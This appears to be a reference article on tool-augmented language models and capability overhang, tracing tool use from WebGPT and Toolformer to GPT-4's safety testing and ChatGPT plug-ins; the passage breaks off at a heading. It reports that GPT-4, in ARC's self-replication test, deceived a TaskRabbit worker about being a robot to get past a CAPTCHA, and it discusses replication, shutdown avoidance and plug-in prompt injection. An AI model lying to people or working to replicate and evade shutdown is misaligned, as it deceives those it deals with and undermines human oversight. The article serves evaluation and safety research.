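# Tool-augmented language models and capability overhang from plug-in ecosystems

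## What tools add to a language model, and what capability overhang means

A tool-augmented language model is a language model that can call on outside programs, data sources or devices while it works. A tool can be a search engine, a calculator, a code interpreter (which runs code the model has written) or a company's customer database. Research systems such as Toolformer could call simple tools by early 2023, and OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside plug-ins that March. From late 2024, almost anyone could publish an add-on for a model already in use, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, or as an agent skill, a bundle of written instructions.

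A language model can fail a task on its own but complete it with the right tool. Developers test a model before release with only some of the tools that people will later attach to it, so the tests can miss things the model can do with other tools. These missed capabilities are called capability overhang. They matter for safety because developers choose safeguards partly based on those tests, and third parties keep making new tools after testing ends.

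### From text to action

On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. If asked for today's weather in Paris, it can write a sentence that looks like a forecast, but it can't find out whether it is raining. It can also write a command to delete a file, but it can't run the command.

What turns the text into action is an ordinary program around the model, which engineers call a scaffold or a harness. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from the developer of the Claude models, has the principle in one line: "The model never runs anything on its own." The exchange goes like this:

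1. The scaffold puts descriptions of the available tools into the prompt. Each description gives the tool's name, what it does and what inputs it needs.
2. The model writes either an ordinary answer or a call, which consists of a tool's name and the inputs for it.
3. The scaffold recognises the call and runs the tool.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model: the question, the call and the result.
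5. The model reads this and either answers or writes another call, in which case the scaffold returns to step 3.

The first step is to describe the tools in the model's prompt. Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, another page for programmers, shows the template that the company fills in, with a line telling the model that it has tools, then the tool definitions, then any instructions from the customer. The sample tool fetches the weather, and it requires a location and accepts a unit of temperature. If a tool fails, the scaffold can send the model the error with an error flag. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same design, in which the definitions, the original prompt, the call and its output all go back to the model before it replies.

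A tool call can be very crude. In the calculator experiments of *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a program just checked whether the model's output began with the word CALCULATOR and a colon.

An agent is a model that repeats this loop to pursue a goal. Its tools can be broader than a weather service. Anthropic, for example, publishes ready-made definitions for a command line and for controlling a browser. A model with a command line can run any program that the machine permits, including one it has just written, so even a few tools can let the system do a very wide range of things.

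### A multiplication with and without a calculator

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had seven models square large numbers, including 4,834,314,033,913, whose square is 23,370,592,178,488,182,514,091,569. Doing this by hand takes 169 single-digit products and many carries. It is harder for a model working alone, because the model writes from left to right while the carries run from right to left. It also has to keep track of earlier results while it produces later digits. According to UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models of two to twelve layers trained in the standard way got less than 1% accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers.

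With a calculator, the model writes a call containing the expression 4834314033913 * 4834314033913. The scaffold passes the expression to the calculator and pastes the 26-digit result into the conversation, and the model copies it into its answer. Because the calculator does the multiplication, the model only has to recognize that the question needs one, write the expression correctly and copy the result accurately.

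Wu and colleagues set 1,000 such problems, with numbers of 4 to 40 digits, and counted only exact answers. These are the shares that each model got right:

| Model | Alone | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

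In the bottom row, Llama3.2-3B, the smallest model, called the calculator on all 1,000 problems when it had the choice, and still got none right. The calculator worked, but the model failed either to use it properly or to carry its output into the answer. Stronger models make the same kind of mistake much less often. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding numbers of up to 100 digits. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution avoided a steep fall in accuracy, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the tool's output.

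The "alone" column may understate what the models can do without a tool, because Wu and colleagues capped every output at 512 tokens, which is probably too few to write out the working for a 30-digit square. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5 got all 35 products right, the largest between two nine-digit numbers. How much a calculator adds therefore depends on the size of the numbers, the model and how much working the tester allows. Commercial models now often use a tool for larger sums, as *Close enough?* (2026) observes, though they still make mistakes.

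The gain from a calculator nearly vanishes when the arithmetic is inside a word problem, where the model can set up the wrong sum and the calculator can't correct it. Wu and colleagues tested models on GSM-Hard, a set of simple word problems with large numbers substituted for small ones. With the calculator, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.72 to 0.75, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 0.66 to 0.64.

### Five things a tool can supply

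A tool can give a language model at least five things: exact computation, fresh or private information, feedback, authority to act, and a procedure written by an expert. Some of these bring out an ability the model already had, while others give the combined system an ability that no prompt could bring out of the model alone.

Most obviously, tools give a model access to fresh or private information. A model cannot work out this morning's share price or the contents of a hospital's records from its training data, so this knowledge belongs to the combined system. The model still has to request the right information and interpret the results, which is a considerable contribution but can go wrong, partly because search results can mislead. In tests by Wu and colleagues, web search raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on 314 short factual questions from 0.38 to 0.76, but lowered GPT-5.5's from 0.65 to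 0.57. When the task was to describe people, places and organisations, search improved 44% of the answers where GPT-OSS-120B had done poorly or moderately well alone, and worsened 32% of those where it had done well.

Computation tools can both add abilities to a model and reveal ones it already has. The ability to multiply 13-digit numbers without error comes from the calculator. But a model may use the right method for an engineering problem and still get the wrong answer because of an arithmetic error, and in that case the calculator reveals the model's engineering ability by preventing the error.

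Feedback from tools mostly reveals abilities the model already has. Suppose a model writes a program with a bug. A code interpreter runs the program and returns an error message that names the faulty line, and the model rewrites the line. The model could already fix the bug but had no indication that there was one. When an agent tries fifty versions and keeps whichever passes a test, the result depends somewhat more on the tool, because the test does part of the selecting.

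Tools can give a model the authority to act without giving it any new knowledge. As Anthropic points out, a model can describe sending an email or changing a record, but it needs a tool to do either. Access to a mail account doesn't change a model's score on a written exam, but it greatly expands what the model can do. People who judge capability by test scores can easily overlook this.

An expert's written procedure can reveal an ability the model already has or give it new knowledge. *Large Language Models: A Mathematical Formulation* (2026) contains a very small example of the first. It compares a model's answers to three multiplications, each of a two-digit and a three-digit number, with and without a method in the prompt. The method broke the task into skills such as multiplying two single digits, and it included a worked example. The model got one product right without the method and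 all three with it. Three problems prove very little, but they illustrate how a model that can already do each small step may need someone to lay the steps out in order. A procedure that contains a trade secret or an unpublished laboratory result adds knowledge that the model never had.

If a tool only reveals an ability the model already has, withdrawing the tool may not remove the ability for long, since a better prompt or a different tool may bring it out again. If the tool is the sole source of the ability, controlling access to the tool works much better. Both kinds of ability count equally when judging what harm a system could do, because someone who gets a dangerous result from a model and a database has that result regardless of which one supplied the ability.

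### Three meanings of "overhang"

Writers on AI use the word for at least three different gaps, and they often leave out which one they mean.

An older use of "overhang" concerns hardware. If the world has far more computing power than today's algorithms can use well, a better algorithm could produce a sudden jump in ability, because the machines to run it would already exist. People call this spare capacity a compute overhang or hardware overhang. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the latter term in his book *Superintelligence* when discussing how abruptly AI might advance. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers define the phrase in several ways. It suggests that the best definition is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs, but its main advice is to avoid the term or define it every time.

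"Capability overhang" can also refer to abilities that nobody has yet found in an existing model. An early example of this use is *Import AI 321* (Clark, 2023), from 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, argued that GPT-4, "like GPT-3 before it, has a capability overhang". The model had improved sharply on hard tests, could now read images and could take in much longer texts, so he reasoned that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do. He expected users to find that out together over the following years. He wrote that nobody therefore knew the full range of plausible misuses either, and called the applications then in view "the comparatively dumb ones". Clark did not give tools as a reason for the overhang, but they fit his argument because new tools are one way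 users discover what a model can do.

Most recently, the term has been used to describe adoption. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. The company reports that among subscribers to its Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user. It also reports that among active paying users of its enterprise product, 19% had never tried data analysis and 12% had never tried search. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the term slightly differently, as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people and countries get from it. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* describes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, making a similar case at the time. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI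 capabilities and applications* remarks that the warning is also advertising, which is fair, since a company that sells AI has an obvious interest in persuading customers to use more of it.

OpenAI's figures may well be right, but they concern abilities that the company already knows about. Customers could underuse those abilities, and a model could also have serious abilities that nobody has discovered, but either can happen without the other. This reference uses "capability overhang" in Clark's sense, to mean abilities that a model has but testing has not shown.

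### Why a test score is a lower bound

In safety testing, pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's abilities and risks before its release. Elicitation is the testers' effort to get the model to do its best, through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training (fine-tuning). Test scores depend on both the model and the elicitation.

The wording of instructions and tool descriptions can strongly affect how a model uses a tool. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, a Gemma-3 model never called the calculator when given instructions written for Qwen3, a different family of models. With a modified prompt, it initially called the calculator on 12.2% of problems. A tester who used only the original instructions would have learned nothing about how the model performs with a calculator, even though one was available. Anthropic tells programmers that a detailed description is by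 far the most important factor in how well a tool works.

The overhang can be written down in simple notation, which is this reference's own. Fix a model and a task. Let S(T) be the score that the model reaches with a set of tools T, where T may also be empty. Let F be all the tool sets that someone could feasibly give the model, and let E be the ones that the testers tried. Then

overhang = max { S(T) : T in F } − max { S(T) : T in E }

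The overhang is the best score over all feasible tool sets minus the best score over the tool sets tested. Every tested set (in E) is also feasible (in F), so the overhang is never negative. The best score in testing is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do with feasible support. The overhang is zero only if the testers included a tool set that no other feasible set can beat.

On the squaring problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.11 without tools and 1.00, the highest possible score, with the calculator. If the testers had tried it only without tools, the formula would give an overhang of 0.89. For GPT-5.5, the overhang would be 0.19. Llama3.2-3B scored zero both with and without the calculator, so this calculator and scaffold revealed no overhang, but another set-up might.

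If search or a calculator lowers the score, the definition still works, because the maximum includes the option of leaving that tool out. Wu and colleagues note that a tool cannot improve on a perfect answer, so a model that scores s alone can gain at most 1 − s. A test that the model already passes almost perfectly will show almost no overhang, whatever tools exist, and testers who want to learn about tools need harder tasks.

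The main difficulty is deciding which tools count as "feasible". If F may include a tool that does the whole job, such as a human expert on the other end of a chat window, then any model that can forward a message gets a perfect score, and the measurement is meaningless. A sensible F contains tools that the people of concern could obtain at a cost they would accept, and that leave the model a real part of the work. Reasonable people will disagree about which tools meet these conditions, so they will arrive at different overhangs.

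The lower bound also holds only if the test is sound. A model can score above its real ability if it saw the answers in training, if the grading is lenient, or if it gets lucky on a small set of questions. When the test is sound, a success shows that the model can do the task with the support it was given, while a failure shows only that it did not.

*The Agency Overhang*, a forum post from the months after GPT-4's release, applied this reasoning to scaffolds as a whole. It argued that a future model might pose little risk by itself but show dangerous abilities once someone plugged it into a powerful scaffold, so rigorous tests without the scaffold could not guarantee safety. The post also noted that people were building scaffolds to work with any underlying model. The logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how much scaffolds add in practice, and the post expressed uncertainty about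 how far they could take GPT-4.

The gap can also change even if the model doesn't. E stops growing when testing ends, but F grows whenever someone publishes a useful tool or makes an existing one affordable to more people. A developer can test again with the new tools or restrict which tools the model may use, but the pre-release score cannot reflect tools that did not exist at the time of testing.

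## 2021 to early 2023: language models learn to call tools

In 2021, teaching a language model to use a new tool took a research project, because a model trained only to continue text does not know which commands a particular tool accepts. Researchers then found ways to teach models with much less human effort, and by February 2023 a model could generate most of its own training examples.

### Tools wired in by hand

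*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, to look things up in a web browser before answering. At each step, the scaffold gave the model a written summary of the question and the current page. The model replied with one command from a short list, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The quoted passages became the references for its final answer.

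To teach the model these commands, contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of themselves answering questions with the browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum on Reddit. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and the researchers used these judgements to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the second model ranked highest. Judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Part of this performance came from choosing among 64 answers, since judges preferred this version to the same browsing model with only one attempt 68% of the time.

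Web access gave WebGPT bad sources as well as good ones. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, but Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for itself. They argued that more capable models should require stronger proof of safety before they get web access.

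*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), from AI21 Labs, proposed a design with many tools. In MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), a small neural network called the router sends each request to the module best suited to it, such as a calculator, a company database or another language model. If no module fits, the request goes to a general language model.

The main experiment tested how well a language model could pass arithmetic problems to a calculator. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to extract the numbers and the operation from a question after training on only 40 single-digit sums. With the calculator, it then got every addition problem right for numbers of up to nine digits. Without a calculator, GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit sums right, 26% of four-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums.

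The system's remaining errors all came from passing the wrong numbers or operation to the calculator. A model trained on sums written in digits got only 16% right when the numbers were written as words. Adding a module also meant retraining the router. This was fairly light work, but the developer had to do it, so users couldn't simply attach their own tools.

### Actions in plain text

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, got a model to use tools without further training. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google. Each example showed a written thought ("I need to search for this"), then an action, then its result, and the model continued the pattern. Thoughts change nothing outside the conversation, but the model reads them before its next action, so they can record a plan or progress.

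The method did best on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores by typing commands. PaLM completed 71% of 134 games with the best of six prompts, but at most 45% with the thoughts removed. An earlier agent, trained on 100,000 expert games for each type of chore, completed 37%.

Access to Wikipedia helped less on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. ReAct scored 27.4%, while the same model reasoning step by step without tools scored 29.4%. The search tool was deliberately weak, returning only the first five sentences of an article or the next sentence that contained a given phrase. Unhelpful search results accounted for 23% of the ReAct failures that the researchers examined. The best score, 35.1%, came from using ReAct first and, when it ran out of steps, taking the most common of 21 tool-free answers. That vote alone scored 33.4%,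 so the tool added 1.7 percentage points when the model could fall back on answering without it.

Researchers disagree about why ReAct works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the prompt's examples resemble the task, rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions. Even replacing words with synonyms could affect the results. If this is right, the 71% depends on well-matched examples. Still, PaLM used an unfamiliar set of commands without any change to its parameters.

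A month after ReAct, *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had a model write its reasoning as a computer program. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, turned each word problem into Python, which an interpreter ran to get the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this method scored 15 percentage points higher than the much larger PaLM reasoning in words.

### A model that selects its own training examples

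WebGPT needed thousands of human demonstrations, and ReAct needed examples suited to each task. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted a model to learn for itself when a tool is useful. The team, mostly at Meta, started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. They gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system that was itself a language model. People wrote only a handful of examples for each tool. The rest of the process was automatic:

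1. The model reads ordinary web text and proposes tool calls at points where one might help. By default, it considers up to five positions in a text and up to five calls at each.
2. A program runs every proposed call and records the result.
3. A filter keeps a call only if its result makes the words that follow easier for the model to predict.
4. The researchers insert the surviving calls and results into the original text and fine-tune the model on it.

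One of the texts gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometers. Just before the number, the model proposed a query to the question-answering system for the river's approximate length, and the system returned 6,853 km. The next words are much easier to predict with this result in the context.

The filter measures that improvement with the prediction loss, which is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. Suppose the text consists of tokens x₁ to xₙ and the proposed call comes just before token xᵢ. For any extra text z placed in front, the loss is

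L(z) = − Σⱼ₌ᵢⁿ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

The weights w are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens after the call, and zero after that, so a result has to help almost immediately. The filter then compares two losses:

L⁺ = L(call with its result)

L⁻ = min { L(no call), L(call without its result) }

Toolformer keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ. The threshold τ was 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, for which useful calls were scarce. L⁻ includes the call without its result, so a tool gets no credit when the wording of the question alone reveals the answer.

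For example, if the model gives each of the next five tokens a probability of 0.1 without the result, L⁻ is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, because the weights add up to 1. If the result raises each probability to 0.5, L⁺ is about 0.69 and the difference is 1.61, so the filter keeps the call. If the result raises each probability only to 0.2, the difference is 0.69, and the filter drops the call unless it was for the calculator or the translator. A threshold of 1.0 requires the result to multiply the probability of the next few tokens by about 2.7 on average.

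The Nile call scored 2.08. A calculator call that divided 85 patients by 23, when the 23 in the text was a percentage, scored −0.02 and failed the filter. The filter also rejected a date lookup before the words "Easter Egg Hunt", which scored just 0.33, although Schick and colleagues considered the call useful. The method was also inefficient, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

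### Results against a model 25 times larger

Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and with Toolformer itself when they blocked its calls. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Toolformer, calls blocked | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts: SQuAD | 22.1 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| Missing facts: Google-RE | 6.3 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| Missing facts: T-REx | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
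| Word problems: ASDiv | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Word problems: SVAMP | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| Word problems: MAWPS | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Facts that change over time: TEMPLAMA | 12.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| Date calculations: DATESET | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Open questions: WebQuestions | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Open questions: Natural Questions | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| Open questions: TriviaQA | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

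Toolformer won on missing facts, word problems and dates, but lost on all three sets of open questions. For those, the researchers switched off its question-answering system because it would have made the task trivial, so Toolformer relied on Wikipedia search. The search engine often returned poor matches, and unlike WebGPT, Toolformer couldn't rephrase a query or look through several results. It also couldn't pass the output of one tool to another. This lowered its score on TEMPLAMA, where the best approach was to look up the date and then ask a question about that date.

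When the questions were in other languages, Toolformer beat GPT-3 in five of the six languages. This is weak evidence that tools helped, because GPT-3 mostly failed to answer in English as instructed, and the original GPT-J did better than Toolformer in German, Chinese and Arabic.

The comparison makes Toolformer look somewhat better than it was. On the missing-facts tests, it consulted the question-answering system 98% of the time, so much of the knowledge came from a second language model. The comparison also used the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, and gave it no worked examples. A year earlier, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) had used prompts with worked examples on the same three sets of word problems. GPT-3's scores in the table are therefore lower bounds as well. Comparing Toolformer with and without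 its calls is cleaner, since only the tools differ. The calls multiplied its scores on word problems by 2.7 to 4.7.

Even those gains depended on the rule the researchers set for starting a tool call. They made the model start one whenever the marker that opens a call was among its ten most likely next tokens. On WebQuestions, the model then called a tool for every question and scored 26.3%. When they required the marker to be the most likely token, it called a tool for only 8.5% of the questions and scored 19.3%, hardly better than with its calls blocked.

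### How capable a model has to be

Schick and colleagues repeated the training on four smaller models, with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, using three of the tools. Models below about 775 million parameters gained little from any tool except Wikipedia search, perhaps because it is easy to use. Larger models got better at the tasks on their own, but they also got better at using tools, so the gap between their scores with and without tools was still large at 6.7 billion parameters.

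ReAct showed a similar pattern at much larger sizes. On HotpotQA, it was the worst of four prompting methods for versions of PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, it became the best of the four at both sizes, and the 8-billion-parameter model then beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods. The smaller models had lacked practice with the format, which a modest amount of training provided.

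Later work has shown that models with well under 775 million parameters can write good tool calls. Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma* presents a 270-million-parameter model specialised for calling functions, released in December 2025 according to Ji (2026), in *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma*. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, trained small models with no human-written examples by having one copy of a model invent tool-calling tasks and another copy solve them. This raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's average score across five tests from 15 to 31, above the 25 scored by a model three times its size without this training. The results don't directly overturn the earlier threshold, because these tests check whether the model writes the right call, whereas Schick and colleagues measured whether tools led to better answers. They do suggest that the threshold reflected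 the training methods of 2023 more than a fixed limit on small models.

### Adding a tool by describing it

By early 2023, testing a language model without tools no longer showed what it could do. On some tests, giving a small model a few tools had improved its score more than a 25-fold increase in size. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) later estimated, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, that Toolformer's gains on its best tests were equivalent to increasing its training compute more than 20-fold. But the developers of WebGPT and Toolformer at least knew which tools their models had, because they had trained the models to use them.

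OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, published in March 2023, describes a system in which plug-in developers supply a file with a field called "description_for_model". In the sample file, this field reads "An app for managing a user's TODOs". When a user switches on a plug-in, its documentation goes into the conversation, and the model can call the plug-in without retraining.

In August 2023, *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* reported that, on existing tests, models given only a tool's documentation did about as well as models given worked examples. On a new test with hundreds of tools, documentation alone worked significantly better than examples alone. Models given only the documentation for four image and video programs also worked out how to combine them to reproduce the functions of two newly released systems.

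## March 2023: the tests of GPT-4 and the plug-ins launched nine days later

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced plug-ins for ChatGPT on 23 March. The company had spent six months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4. Most of the results it published are for the model without tools, but outside testers gave GPT-4 tools in a few experiments.

### GPT-4 on its own

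OpenAI published a long report on GPT-4's risks, the *GPT-4 System Card*, alongside the model. The report draws on the work of more than 50 outside experts who tried to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice known as red teaming. OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, according to Murgia's *Financial Times* article *OpenAI’s red team* (2023).

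The experts worked with early versions of GPT-4. One, GPT-4-early, could follow instructions but had few safety measures. OpenAI then trained the public version further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The company's report left out custom fine-tuning and image input, and acknowledged that people could unlock more abilities in GPT-4 than it covered.

OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to build a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon, partly because materials and laboratory equipment are hard to get. The model sometimes saved testers several hours of research compared with ordinary search engines, with no loss of accuracy. But many of its answers were too vague to use or contained errors, especially the longer ones, and the testers couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances.

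In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the code was short enough for it to read at once. It did poorly at writing programs to exploit those flaws, and it was no better than existing tools at exploring a network.

A tool might fix some of these weaknesses. GPT-4 had trouble listing targets for a phishing attack (a fraudulent message that tricks someone into giving up a password, for example) and using recent information about them. Yet it wrote realistic messages when a tester supplied the background on a target, and a search engine can supply background too. OpenAI recognised the general problem, and warned that people seeking weapons might benefit from combining GPT-4 with web browsing and open-source tools.

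Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, one of the expert testers, also limited her verdict to GPT-4 by itself. She spent about 10 hours testing the model and told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that she "didn't think it was that scary". *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (Gaulkin, 2023) reports that she thought the question would need more attention if someone connected the model to other systems. Gaulkin could not establish whether any of the expert testers had used the plug-ins OpenAI had announced by then.

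### Testing whether GPT-4 could copy itself

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4, given tools, could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

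ARC broke the problem into smaller tasks, such as installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then provided the solution, serving as the tool that got GPT-4 past the barrier.

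Overall, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But ARC couldn't fine-tune the model and had no access to the final version, which could take in longer texts and was better at solving some relevant problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

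ARC's team later tested the released version, still without fine-tuning it. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four agents, three built from GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, which each had one attempt at each of 12 tasks. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system. The researchers chose tasks they thought any system capable of replicating itself could mostly do. When a model refused a task, they edited its reply so it would continue, because they were measuring ability, not willingness.

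GPT-4-early completed one of the 12 tasks, and the released model completed four with nearly the same scaffold. The released model completed only two when its scaffold had a command line but no dedicated browser and no way to delegate. The two tasks it completed only with the fuller scaffold both required reading a web page, so the browser probably made the difference. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the numbers are tiny and the team had developed the browser partly on one of those two tasks.

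None of the agents came close to replicating itself. They got stuck in loops, invented results and misdiagnosed errors. Kinniment and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that casual users could bring these models close to self-replication without fine-tuning. But they said their tests did not establish an upper limit on the risk, since people might fine-tune the model, write a better scaffold or build custom tools and plug-ins. Their GPT-4 agents also did not use the versions that supported OpenAI's plug-ins, which they thought would plausibly make more capable agents.

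Models have become much better at such tasks since then. TakeOverBench's *RepliBench*, a page that tracks results on a later set of 86 replication tasks, lists a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. Success on the separate tasks does not mean that a model could combine them in the real world, but the failures of 2023 do not show what current models can do.

### GPT-4 with chemistry tools

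In another experiment, one of OpenAI's testers connected GPT-4 to several chemistry tools, including a literature search, a program for looking up molecules, a planner that proposed modified compounds, and a tool that checked whether a compound could be bought. The tester asked for a compound with properties similar to those of a leukaemia drug. GPT-4 combined the tools to find alternatives that were available to buy.

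The drug was harmless for the purposes of the test, but OpenAI noted that someone could use the same approach to look for alternatives to dangerous compounds. When the tester tried to order one of the proposed chemicals, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address. OpenAI said that finding out how much such requirements hinder buyers would take further investigation across suppliers and countries.

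Much of the chemical ability in this experiment came from the tools. The planner proposed the modifications, and a catalogue listed what was for sale. GPT-4 chose which tool to use and passed results between them. When one tool rejected its input, GPT-4 used another to convert the input to the right form. This is less impressive than designing a molecule unaided, but it can save a user from learning several specialised programs.

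The experiment does not contradict the finding that GPT-4 couldn't design new biochemical substances on its own, because the tasks were different. OpenAI also described only one successful example and gave no success rate. That example used GPT-4-early, so neither this experiment nor ARC's original test used the exact model released to the public.

OpenAI sensibly concluded from the example that powerful AI systems should be "evaluated and adversarially tested in context", meaning together with the tools, people and organisations around them, and that developers should build in a margin of safety. It also advised developers to plan for sudden jumps in the abilities of a model already in use, which it said could come from fine-tuning or from prompts that elicit step-by-step reasoning. It did not say how large the margin should be or how a developer could test for tools that didn't exist yet.

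### How the plug-ins worked

Nine days later, OpenAI announced plug-ins, which let other companies connect their services to ChatGPT. The first 12 partners were Expedia, FiscalNote, Instacart, KAYAK, Klarna, Milo, OpenTable, Shopify, Slack, Speak, Wolfram and Zapier. Their plug-ins offered services such as travel searches, restaurant bookings, grocery shopping and mathematics. Zapier stood out because it links to thousands of other applications.

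To make a plug-in, a developer first needed an API, an interface through which one program can send requests to another. Many companies had one already. The developer then wrote two documents:

- A specification listed the requests that the API accepted and the information that each one required.
- A short manifest file, the one with the description for the model, also held a description for people and pointed to the specification. It stated whether users had to log in and whom to contact about the plug-in.

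Users couldn't see the message that described their active plug-ins to the model. It included the available requests and some examples, according to OpenAI documentation that a developer quotes in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*. Developers in another thread, *How are the ai-plugin.json and OpenAPI spec converted*, mention a limit of three active plug-ins at a time.

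The hidden message put text written by an outside company directly into the model's instructions. A badly or dishonestly written description could affect the model's behaviour, and the user wouldn't see the description.

OpenAI supplied two plug-ins of its own. The first was a web browser limited to GET requests, which fetch pages. It couldn't submit a form or complete a purchase, because those actions usually take a POST request, which sends data to a website. The 2021 paper "WebGPT" had warned about form-filling. The browser ran separately from OpenAI's other systems and fetched its results through Microsoft's Bing, whose filters screened out some harmful material. OpenAI wrote that restricting the browser to GET requests reduced the safety risks but didn't eliminate them.

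The second was a Python code interpreter. Users could upload files and download the results. It ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, and had no internet access. OpenAI admitted that this made the interpreter less useful, but thought it was the right trade-off at first.

These limits applied only to OpenAI's own two plug-ins. Many of the others were meant to let ChatGPT act on a user's behalf, so they had to be able to send data. OpenAI required developers to ask the user for confirmation for POST requests. This safeguard depended on the developer building the step properly and on the user reading the request before agreeing to it.

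### What OpenAI found, and how it released the plug-ins

Before the launch, OpenAI's staff and outside collaborators looked for ways plug-ins could cause harm. They found that plug-ins released without safeguards could send spam and fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions, misuse the information users sent them, and carry out prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. OpenAI said it used these findings to restrict risky behaviour and show users more clearly what a plug-in was doing.

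The company also released plug-ins gradually, starting with a small group of users and developers from a waiting list and giving priority to ChatGPT Plus subscribers. It planned to widen access as it learned from this group's experience. It invited outside researchers to contribute tests of the plug-ins' safety and capabilities.

OpenAI tested plug-ins before releasing them, and its testers found problems. Its announcement describes ways plug-ins might misbehave, but doesn't report how much they improved GPT-4's performance on dangerous tasks. Even a plug-in that is secure and not deceptive can give a model an ability that nobody has measured.

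A gradual release limits how many people can misuse a new tool, but it does less to help testers keep up with new tools, because developers can write plug-ins so quickly. Willison (2023), a programmer outside OpenAI, announced the day after the launch that he had built a plug-in that answers questions about data hosted in Datasette, his own publishing software.

### The argument over the launch

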